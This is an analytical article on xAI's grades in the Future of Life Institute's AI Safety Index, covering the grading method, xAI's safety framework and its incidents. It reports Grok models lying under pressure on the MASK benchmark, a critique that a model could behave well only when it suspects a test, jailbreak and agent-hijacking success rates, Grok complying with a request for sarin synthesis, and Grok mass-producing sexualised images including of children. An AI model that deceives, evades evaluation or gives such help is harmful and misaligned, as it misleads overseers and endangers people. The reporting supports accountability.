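# xAI's Grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

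## How the index turns evidence into a grade

The AI Safety Index grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has issued four editions since December 2024, and a panel of outside experts gave the grades in each. The two-page summary of FLI's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", because competition often rewards profit over safety.

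Elon Musk founded xAI, one of the companies on the card, in 2023. It makes the Grok models and the chatbot of the same name, and since 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk's connection with FLI is older than xAI. In January 2015 he gave FLI $10 million for research into keeping AI beneficial. In March 2023 he signed FLI's open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that July he announced xAI.

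xAI has appeared in every edition. Its rank does not follow its letters closely: with its two Ds it stood fourth, at the head of the lower group.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Evidence up to | xAI's grade | xAI's score | xAI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 27 November 2024 | D- | 0.75 | 5th |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 24 June 2025 | D | 1.23 | 4th |
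| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 8 November 2025 | D | 1.17 | 4th |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 3 June 2026 | F | 0.65 | 7th |

Each grade describes a company as it stood at the cut-off, some weeks before publication. Grok 4 came out too late to count in the July 2025 edition, and Grok 4.1 came out too late for the next one. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the release of that edition on 2 December.

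### From grading sheets to a letter

FLI's staff first compile grading sheets, which are divided into six subject areas, or domains. For each domain, the sheets list indicators, which are single items of evidence such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy, and record what the staff found on each company. Most of the material is public: research papers, policy documents, news reports and model cards, which companies issue with a model to report how they tested it and what they found.

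The sheets printed with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) include, for example, an indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help with severe harm). Staff recorded whether each company had reported tests of its flagship model on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and scheming, and how fully. Anthropic's entry on biological and chemical weapons lists more than ten evaluations, while the entry for xAI's Grok 3 is "None".

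Companies can add to the public evidence through a survey. The first survey had 85 questions. Since 2025 FLI has used a shorter one with 34 or 35, focused on topics companies publish little about, such as whistleblowing rules and internal use of new models. xAI answered the first three surveys but, like Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

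The six domains, under the names FLI has used since 2025, are these:

- Risk Assessment covers the tests that a company has in fact run on its current flagship model, by itself or through outsiders. It includes elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability.
- Current Harms covers results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy and protection against tampering with safeguards. In July 2026 FLI added major safety incidents and military use.
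- Safety Frameworks covers a company's published rules for identifying severe risks from its models and acting on them. A central part of any such framework is its thresholds, the test results or capability levels at which the company undertakes to do something.
- Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.
- Governance & Accountability covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
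- Information Sharing covers openness about how models work and what has gone wrong with them, for instance whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a chatbot before a user types anything. Voluntary commitments and positions on AI safety law also count here.

The reviewers receive the sheets and the survey answers together. They are unpaid, and FLI drew the first panel mainly from universities to limit conflicts of interest, according to the web page for its *AI Safety Index* (2024). Each reviewer grades only the domains within their expertise and gives each company one letter per domain.

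FLI sets no weights among the indicators, so reviewers can weigh the same evidence differently. One reviewer of the July 2025 safety frameworks gave more weight to risk treatment and governance, reasoning that understanding a risk matters little when nobody has the power to act on it. The reviewers do share a scale of absolute standards. For Risk Assessment, the scale in Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) assigns a C to a serious effort with notable limitations, a D to assessments too thin to gauge the level of risk, and an F to a company that has not seriously engaged.

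FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3, so a D- is worth 0.7. FLI averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. xAI's domain scores in July 2025 were 0, 1.5, 1.5, 0.23, 1.85 and 2.3, in the order of the list above. They add up to 7.38, and dividing by six gives the published score of 1.23.

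Every domain therefore carries the same weight, regardless of how many indicators it has. Since December 2025, Information Sharing has had ten indicators and Safety Frameworks has had four. If a reviewer weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each Safety Frameworks indicator would make up 1/24 of that reviewer's overall grade, and each Information Sharing indicator would make up 1/60.

FLI appears to convert the average back to a letter by rounding down, giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.67 in December 2025 was 0.03 short of a B- and earned a C+. Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 earned a D-. The scores and letters in all four editions fit this rule, except in two places where FLI's reports are inconsistent. The July 2025 summary table gives DeepSeek a D for Current Harms, while the detailed table gives it a D-. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety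 Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text. In both cases, the lower letter fits the rule.

The rule lowered three of xAI's four grades. If scores had been rounded to the nearest letter, its D-, D, D and F would have been D-, D+, D+ and D-. The scale has no grade between D- and F, so every score below 0.7 becomes an F.

### Limits of the method

FLI grades mostly from what companies choose to publish, and it concedes that this makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice. The index also omits some important precautions, such as what a company spends on protecting its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. FLI tries to address these problems by picking indicators on which the evidence does show differences, and by offering the survey as a way to fill gaps. This is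 reasonable for companies that reply. When a company does not, as with xAI in July 2026, a blank in the sheets can mean that it ran no test or that it ran one and did not disclose it. Secrecy is arguably a safety failing too, since outsiders cannot rely on a precaution they cannot see, but it is different from taking no precaution, and a low grade in Risk Assessment does not distinguish between the two.

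The index may also give a company with long, polished documents more credit than its conduct deserves. FLI cannot check what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". Such errors would widen the gap between the leaders and xAI, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

FLI also keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The averages sometimes hint at the individual grades. For example, xAI's 0.23 for Existential Safety in July 2025 matches the average of two Fs and one D-, and the other companies' scores in that domain also fit a group of three graders. FLI set a minimum of three graders in December 2025, while at least four people graded every domain in the first edition. With so few graders,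 the scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

FLI is an advocacy organisation, and it chooses the companies, indicators, evidence and panel for the index. Its president, Max Tegmark, invited the first reviewers. Two of them, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the same 2023 letter as Musk. Another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Some indicators also reflect FLI's position. Of the ten in Information Sharing, one records whether the company answered FLI's survey and another whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. FLI went further in the first edition, lowering the transparency grade by one step for any company that did not engage with the survey. xAI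 had answered the survey, so its grade was not lowered.

FLI responds that it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that these reviewers, not its staff, give the grades. It also publishes the grading sheets and survey answers in full, with links, so anyone can check the evidence behind a grade. This answers part of the objection. Reviewers who worry about extinction will probably grade hard, but they will grade every company hard (none has ever scored above a C+), so any resulting bias would affect the level of the grades more than the order of the companies. Musk's past funding and support of FLI would, if anything, suggest leniency towards xAI, but the grades show little sign of it.

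### Comparing one edition with another

FLI describes its panel and indicators as largely stable, which is fair for the last two editions but less so for the whole series. Six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had also served in December 2025, and all 35 indicators carried over. Only Krueger, Russell, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have sat on all four panels. The number of indicators fell from 42 to 33 after the first edition. In December 2025 FLI dropped two tests of resistance to attack, because it could not repeat them on new models, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. The lobbying indicator has moved from the transparency domain to governance and back, so a domain may measure slightly different things in different editions even when its name stays the same.

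Smaller decisions can affect a grade as much. For the first edition, FLI told reviewers that it would add a bonus for xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI because they were smaller companies behind the frontier, but it then dropped the idea "for the sake of simplicity". FLI describes the bonus in one place as a third of a point and in another as a third of a grade step. A third of a point would have raised xAI's score from 0.75 to 1.08 and its grade from D- to D, while a third of a step would have left the grade at D-.

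Small differences in score can therefore mean very little. Suppose that three reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a company's F to a D. The domain score rises by 0.33 and the overall score by nearly 0.06. xAI cleared the line for a D- by 0.05 in December 2024 and missed it by 0.05 in July 2026, so only a tenth of a point separates its first grade, a D-, from its latest, an F. (Meta received an F in the first edition with a score of 0.65, the same score as xAI in July 2026.) A single vote has less effect when there are more graders, but FLI does not state how many people graded each domain in that edition.

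The same caution applies to xAI's rank. In December 2025 it came fourth with 1.17, and the four companies behind it all scored between 0.98 and 1.12. If two or three reviewers had changed their minds, the order of these five companies could have been different. Google DeepMind, in third place, was well ahead of them with 2.08.

Comparing xAI with the other companies gives a rough sense of which changes in its score are real. Between the first and second editions, its score rose by 0.48. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also rose, by an average of 0.48, in a year when FLI had cut the number of indicators and changed the panel. xAI's step from D- to D is therefore poor evidence that it improved relative to its American rivals. The later dip from 1.23 to 1.17 is too small to mean anything. The fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large for a single reviewer in a single domain to have caused,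 and none of the top three companies moved by more than 0.07 between the same two editions. But DeepSeek also fell by 0.55 and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) by 0.24, so some of xAI's drop may reflect a panel that had become stricter with all the lower-scoring companies.

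## December 2025: a published framework and an unchanged D

Musk and xAI's staff presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration on 9 July 2025. A day earlier, the Grok chatbot on X, Musk's social network, had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) pointed out that nobody mentioned this during the demonstration. xAI released the model without a model card, so outsiders could not tell how the company had tested it.

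xAI had promised better. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include disclosing what a model can do and how the company assessed its risks. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless". Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had in fact run dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about a card.

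The company did respond on a narrower point. Marks had cited examples of Grok 4 searching for Musk's views before it answered political questions. xAI explained that when a user asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompts and published the details.

### The August framework and its two thresholds

On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and the final version of its safety framework. xAI calls this document a risk management framework. It had published a first version, the *RMF Draft* (2025), in February and had promised an update within three months.

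The final framework (xAI, 2025) covers two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it focuses on weapons of mass destruction and on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, where the harm could exceed a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control means that an AI system escapes human direction or works against human interests. xAI calls such scenarios speculative and looks instead for traits that could make them more likely, such as deception and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them).

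xAI's protections vary by danger. The company worked with experts from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the think tank RAND and other organizations to identify five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods. It uses filters to block conversations about these steps. For cyberattacks, it relies on Grok to refuse plainly criminal requests, citing outside testers who found its models less able than a human professional. It runs no tests on nuclear or radiological weapons, reasoning that governments guard the information and materials.

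The framework sets two numerical thresholds. For biology and chemistry, xAI requires an "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries", measured on an internal set of harmless and restricted questions that it developed with SecureBio. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) does not list a result for this test by name. The closest result it gives is from a broader test of thousands of requests, in several languages, that show clear criminal intent. Grok 4 answered 0% of them, and at most 1% when testers added jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a model's safeguards. Grok 4 may well have met the threshold, but the card does not establish this, because people who want help with a weapon can ask without revealing their purpose.

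For loss of control, xAI requires a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public benchmark with about 1,000 questions. Testers ask the model a question in a situation where a lie would be useful, then ask about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. An answer counts as a lie if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, so it met xAI's requirement.

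This limit is generous. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets for the December edition include MASK results for all eight companies, and only Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which lied 50.3% of the time, would have failed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied 3.9% of the time.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

xAI presents the MASK limit as a condition for deploying a model, but attaches no consequence to a breach, such as a pause, a second test or an extra safeguard. Its passage on deployment decisions leaves room for the opposite. There xAI undertakes to "balance various factors" and allows that the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example is a model with a high risk of misuse for hacking, which trusted parties might still receive if it helped defenders more than attackers.

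It is also unclear who decides. xAI designates "risk owners" but doesn't give their names or posts, and it mentions no committee or board with a say. The framework lists some firm measures, such as revoking accounts, calling the police and shutting a system down, but xAI says only that it "may" take them when it learns of an imminent threat. A bad test result does not trigger them.

xAI first breached the 50% limit within a week. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model. xAI released the model anyway, without mentioning the limit. It reasoned that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous knowledge and hacking.

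The second reason has some merit, since a less capable model can do less damage. But the threshold has no exception for weak or specialised models, and xAI acknowledges in the same card that customers can use this one for general chat. Another result in the card matters more for a coding agent, and no threshold applies to it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to divert a model from its task towards something malicious, they succeeded against this model 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

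The episode supports FLI's criticism that xAI's thresholds "do not clearly influence deployment decisions". FLI's other main criticism, narrow coverage, is more accurate about the thresholds than about the framework as a whole. xAI discusses cyberattacks and nuclear weapons at some length but sets no numerical threshold for either. It mentions automated AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test for, only as something it may measure. Grok 4's model card includes results for hacking and persuasion, but readers cannot tell what score would have worried xAI.

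FLI takes its four criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of such documents, but FLI's panel does the scoring. According to the sheets' entries on those criteria, xAI ties neither threshold to a particular threat or safeguard, has no process for finding unknown risks, and provides for no audit or oversight body. FLI lists the finished framework as xAI's one highlight of progress, but xAI scored 1.50 in this domain, the same as in July, when only the draft existed.

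### A harsher assessment

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety work through the project AI Lab Watch, thinks the framework does very little to reduce risk. The central objection is that MASK tests whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, while the greater danger is a model that has goals of its own and behaves well whenever it may be under test. Such a model could get an excellent score. Stein-Perlman also considers the 50% limit laxer than it looks, because evasions and refusals do not count as lies. The older Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

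xAI partly concedes the first point in the framework, where it warns that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. It does not explain why it then rests its only loss-of-control threshold on a test of this kind.

Stein-Perlman also doubts two of xAI's factual claims. One is that its security would stop a motivated thief without state backing from taking critical model information. A week after xAI made that claim, Musk said that an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code repository. The other is that Grok 4 refuses almost all harmful requests. In the week after the card appeared, the model still complied with a direct request for a procedure to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it had stopped by the time of the critique. This was a spot check by one person, but it suggests that xAI's test was too easy.

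When the critique went out again a week later in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, Stein-Perlman reported that xAI had not replied and that no one else had disagreed. The framework still has some merits. Stein-Perlman calls its plans for transparency better than nothing, and singles out the plan to assess how xAI uses AI internally. The thresholds are poor, but they are at least numerical. Anthropic and OpenAI define theirs mostly in words, which makes a breach harder to spot from outside. Outsiders could catch xAI breaking its own rule because it had published both the limit and the result.

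### Why the grade stayed at D

xAI's overall score had hardly changed since July, but several of its domain scores had.

| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change | December grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0.00 | 1.18 | +1.18 | D |
| Current Harms | 1.50 | 0.57 | -0.93 | F |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 | D+ |
| Existential Safety | 0.23 | 0.40 | +0.17 | F |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.85 | 1.20 | -0.65 | D |
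| Information Sharing | 2.30 | 2.20 | -0.10 | C |

The gain in Risk Assessment comes largely from the Grok 4 model card. In July, the entry on biological and chemical weapons was blank. This time the reviewers had results from several benchmarks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and from tests of deception, sycophancy and persuasion. On a test of practical virology, where human experts score 22.1%, xAI reports 60% for the version of Grok 4 that developers use and 71% for the consumer version. Scores that high make the filters on biological questions important, but the card describes safeguards as they stood in August, not during the model's first six weeks of public release.

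A D was still a reasonable grade. FLI's staff found no account of elicitation in the card, so the true abilities of Grok 4 may be higher than the scores. They found no tests of automated AI research either. xAI pays outsiders who discover ordinary security flaws, but its bounty programme excludes the behaviour of the models. (No company on the card had run a controlled trial of whether its current model helps people cause harm, or had commissioned an independent review of its evaluations.)

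In its response to the company survey, xAI said that outside evaluators had tested its model before broad internal use, with more than five weeks of access to a version without the usual safety training or filters, longer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported. But xAI did not name the evaluators, and it reserved the right to review and redact their findings. The first version of the Grok 4 card had named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI removed the name a day or two later without changing the date on the card, and kept the claim that outside testing had shown Grok 4 to be weaker than a professional hacker. Outsiders cannot check that claim without knowing who did the testing.

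The fall in Current Harms is mostly due to one benchmark, Stanford's HELM AIR. It consists of 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories, and a model's score is the share that it appropriately refuses. Grok 4 scored 0.40, the lowest of the eight models, while GPT-5 scored 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90. xAI, however, reported that Grok 4 answered almost no harmful requests. The results probably differ largely because xAI tested requests that showed clear intent to commit serious crimes, while HELM AIR also covers matters such as defamation and surveillance. The benchmark entry also lists the July release of Grok 4, so the test may not have included safeguards that xAI added in August.

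Other results in the domain were mixed. Grok 4 scored lowest of the six models with results on HELM Safety, a second Stanford benchmark, and FLI's staff found no watermarking of its text or images. But it came third of eight on the Center for AI Safety's six benchmarks, ahead of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reviewer who gave those benchmarks more weight could have defended a D. The fall since July also reflects changes in the tests and the move from Grok 3 to Grok 4, so it does not mean that xAI's products had become more harmful by that amount. The domain had no indicator yet for incidents such as the "MechaHitler" posts.

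The 0.65 drop in Governance & Accountability is odd, because xAI's answers on whistleblowing were fairly good. It has no public whistleblowing policy, but in the survey it described who oversees reports, how it keeps investigations independent, what employees can report and how it protects them from retaliation. FLI notes that this was more detail than the other companies in the lower group gave. A more likely reason for the drop is xAI's legal form. The July edition had credited xAI with being a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Reports then emerged that xAI had dropped that status, and FLI's December summary of the domain lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as having it. If xAI had already given up the status when the July panel graded it, part of the drop corrects an earlier mistake.

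xAI's grades in the remaining domains barely changed. In Existential Safety, where no company scored above a D, xAI had made no commitments to monitor or control its own models and showed no evidence of more than minimal safety research. Information Sharing was again its best domain. Musk speaks often about extreme risks, and the company had published Grok's system prompt, though only after two controversies over changes to the prompt that it described as unauthorised.

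xAI lost ground in that domain on international commitments. It submitted no report to the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary scheme for disclosing how companies manage AI risks, and it signed only part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

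Even the chapter xAI signed requires more than the company's August framework contains. Signatories agree to base release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, to give a committee or independent body oversight of risk management, and to appoint someone to check that the process works. They must also always treat harmful manipulation as a serious risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but xAI's framework has no threshold for manipulation. xAI (2025) published a successor framework on 31 December, too late for this edition of the index.

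FLI's Max Tegmark told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, since four of the five American companies now answer the survey. xAI was one of the four. Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) covered the new edition on 3 December. In an updated version of the story by Kachwala, a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised further work on safety and governance, and six companies had not immediately responded. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated response.

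## July 2026: the fall to F

xAI received its first F in July 2026. Its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and its rank from fourth of eight to seventh of nine, ahead of only DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, a newcomer to the index. By then xAI was part of SpaceX, but FLI still graded it under its own name. Meta overtook it by improving. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overtook it even though their own scores fell and neither has published a safety framework. On the web page for the edition, the Future of Life Institute lists recent progress at six of the nine companies, and xAI is not one of them.

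The scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives letter grades for the six domains but no numerical scores. If FLI rounded down as before, each letter still limits how much xAI's score in that domain can have changed.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D (1.18) | D- | -0.2 to -0.5 |
| Current Harms | F (0.57) | F | +0.1 to -0.6 |
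| Safety Frameworks | D+ (1.50) | D | -0.2 to -0.5 |
| Existential Safety | F (0.40) | F | +0.3 to -0.4 |
| Governance & Accountability | D (1.20) | F | -0.5 to -1.2 |
| Information Sharing | C (2.20) | D | -0.9 to -1.2 |

xAI's domain scores added up to 7.05 in December and to about 3.9 in July. Information Sharing and Governance & Accountability account for at least 1.4 of the 3.15 points lost, and perhaps for as much as 2.4. Both depend heavily on what a company discloses. The worst incident of the period, the use of Grok to make sexualised images of real people, counted in a domain where xAI had only 0.57 left to lose.

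xAI missed a D- by only 0.05, which a single reviewer could have made up, but its rank is more secure. To draw level with Alibaba Cloud it would have needed another 0.22, or about 1.3 points spread over the six domains.

### Sexualised images of real people

In early January 2026, people used Grok on X to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets cite a Bloomberg report that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children.

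The company first responded on 4 January with a post on X warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 15 January a second post announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The next day the Guardian reported that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and then share them on X.

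In March, three teenagers brought a class action against xAI, alleging that Grok's image generator had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. The same month, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited such material in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about xAI's access to classified networks. FLI's account does not cover how regulators responded.

The images probably kept xAI's grade for Current Harms at F, although other evidence supported a higher one. On HELM AIR, the benchmark that had hurt it most in December, its score rose from 0.40 with Grok 4 to 0.77 with Grok 4.3, level with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It again came third of eight on the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks. One of these uses hazardous virology questions that a model should refuse, so a lower score is better. Grok 4.3 scored 43.9, close to the 42.3 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The other six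 models scored 84 or more. Grok 4.3's results on attacks against AI agents were poor, but so were those of several competitors.

DeepSeek received a D-, although its model did worse than Grok on two of the four sets of benchmarks, tied on a third and was ahead by only 0.01 on HELM AIR. Unlike xAI, DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its best models without safeguards against tampering. Its main incident was an unsecured database of user chats. When the reviewers explained xAI's F, they pointed to the "mass generation of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material) and to Grok's use to "nudify people including minors".

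OpenAI's C is harder to reconcile with this. The sheets list several deaths in which families or prosecutors say ChatGPT played a part, and it is not obvious that these should count for less than the images. OpenAI had stronger benchmark results, and it disputes ChatGPT's responsibility for at least one of the attacks. Grok's role is less open to dispute because it made the images itself. FLI's scale reserves an F for widespread failures with minimal or ineffective safeguards, and xAI's conduct in January fits that description.

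The two new indicators in this domain were major incidents and military use. In July 2025 xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In December the Pentagon chose Grok for a platform open to about 3 million military and civilian staff. A Pentagon official said after Warren's letter that Grok had been set up but was not yet in use.

FLI's report says xAI is committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints", but according to the sheets, Hegseth used those words to describe the Pentagon's own plans. The mistake may not have affected the grade, because FLI reports that Anthropic was the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly counted against it.

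### "Gaping holes" in testing

For Risk Assessment, the reviewers had the November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, although other parts of the sheets already covered Grok 4.3. All the test results the sheets cite from that card come from three pages, while Anthropic's section on biological and chemical risks alone is eleven pages long. A longer section isn't necessarily better, but for most of the other companies with test results, FLI's staff also recorded whether the company had tested the version of the model it released. The sheets have no such entry for xAI.

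One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. The largest is in testing for AI research and development ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all report testing whether their models can do this work, partly because a model that speeds up AI development could make later models harder to evaluate and control. The Future of Life Institute found no such test for Grok 4.1. The model card includes results from two hacking benchmarks, on which Grok 4.1 performed well below human experts. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included simulated attacks on whole networks and searches for new flaws in widely used software.

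The reviewers also called xAI's elicitation weak. Testers can draw out more of a model's ability by giving it tools, allowing it more computing time or several attempts, or removing the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta report doing all of these. xAI reports only that it used versions without safeguards for its tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. Weak elicitation matters most for hacking, where xAI bases its reassurance on the model's low ability.

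Even so, FLI's staff had found no account of elicitation in the Grok 4 card, so xAI had improved slightly on this point. The AI research tests had been missing before, too. But the model's behaviour and the evidence of outside testing had both worsened. Grok 4.1 showed more deception and manipulation in xAI's own tests. In December, xAI had reported in its survey response that outside evaluators had more than five weeks of access, whereas the July entry on external testing reads "Not specified in the system card".

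xAI had reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 on MASK, the benchmark behind its loss-of-control threshold. The Center for AI Safety's figure for Grok 4.3 is 48.3%, just inside xAI's limit of 50%. Two competitors, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.8% and Mistral Large 3 at 58.6%, would have failed xAI's requirement.

xAI's D- still ranked fifth among the nine companies in this domain. The four below it received Fs, and the sheets record almost no risk testing by any of them.

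### A grade for an old framework

FLI names xAI among the companies that "published and updated fuller frameworks" ahead of new legal deadlines. But its sheets for the Safety Frameworks domain describe only xAI's framework of 20 August 2025, which the panel had already graded in December. xAI had published a successor on 31 December, five months before the cut-off, so the D is weak evidence about the framework that xAI had in force by July.

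Much the same panel therefore graded the same document twice, giving it 1.50 in December and less than 1.30 in July. Since the document was the same, the difference must come from the reviewers or from what they compared it with. By July, Robert Trager had joined the panel, Google DeepMind and Meta had updated their frameworks, and FLI had added US state laws to the sheets as points of reference.

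xAI's August framework looks weaker beside those laws. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The August framework sets its threshold at a hundred deaths. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model and what internal governance ensures they follow their own rules, and the August framework has little detail on either.

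The reviewers credited xAI with "some useful threat modeling and risk-identification thresholds". But they concluded that the thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because there was no decision-making authority or oversight body. The release of xAI's coding model in August 2025 had already suggested that the thresholds were not binding.

Other companies have a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers, and Google DeepMind has not made clear who could stop a release. FLI also urges Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds more measurable. xAI's two thresholds are already measurable, but xAI has no procedure connecting them to a decision, and FLI asks for one in two of its three recommendations to the company.

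### The unreturned survey

The Future of Life Institute emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026. xAI did not return it, and the institute does not say why.

Not returning the form could lower xAI's grade twice, because taking part is itself an indicator in Information Sharing. With equal weights, moving that indicator from an A to an F would take nearly 0.07 off the overall score, so returning the form might have been enough to avoid the F.

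Without xAI's survey answers, the reviewers also had less evidence. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, as do three of the four indicators in Governance & Accountability. In December, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy but had described its internal one in some detail in the survey. In July, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy, and FLI credits Meta and Google DeepMind with sharing details through the survey or publishing related material. For xAI, the only whistleblowing information in the sheets on its framework is that employees can go to government agencies with concerns about imminent threats. The company may have kept the policy it described in 2025, but the reviewers had no current account of it.

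That probably explains much of the drop from D to F, though failing to reply did not guarantee an F. Alibaba Cloud did not reply either and received a D-, despite a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies for which there was little evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that no retaliation had come to light.

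The survey also bears on the finding that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. FLI used survey answers to describe the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Z.ai's entry lists a team of more than ten technical staff. xAI did not answer the survey this time. Someone there evidently tested Grok 4.1 and wrote the framework, but neither document shows how many people do this work or what authority they have. A company could still receive credit without replying, as Alibaba Cloud did when the reviewers recognised its dedicated safety team. The finding therefore fairly describes what xAI has shown outsiders, but it is weaker evidence about whom the company employs.

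A single unreturned survey counted against xAI in several domains, so part of the fall reflects a change in what the company was willing to tell FLI. This makes the overall score harder to interpret.

### Musk's warnings and xAI's conduct

Information Sharing had been xAI's best domain in every edition since July 2025. In July 2026 it tied for best with Safety Frameworks, but with only a D. The fall of at least 0.9 is the largest that xAI's letter grades can establish. The survey explains some of the fall, but technical transparency does not easily explain the rest, because xAI did comparatively well there. It had published some of Grok's system prompts, although it had no document setting out how the model should behave. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind published neither and still received a B-.

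The reviewers' comments on xAI in this domain mainly concerned policy. They described the company as "largely silent on most policy questions", apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety. They also saw a "gap between Musk's communications and corporate communications/actions", whereas in December his readiness to talk about extreme risks had counted in xAI's favour.

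FLI groups xAI with OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose leaders' "reassuring public messaging" differs from their conduct. That description fits Musk badly, because he is better known for alarming people about AI than for reassuring them. FLI's more specific criticism is stronger. If Musk believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, xAI ought to have tests for automated AI research, someone with the authority to stop a release, and a plan for controlling its most capable models. The reviewers found none of these in the evidence they had, and xAI's grade for Existential Safety remained an F.

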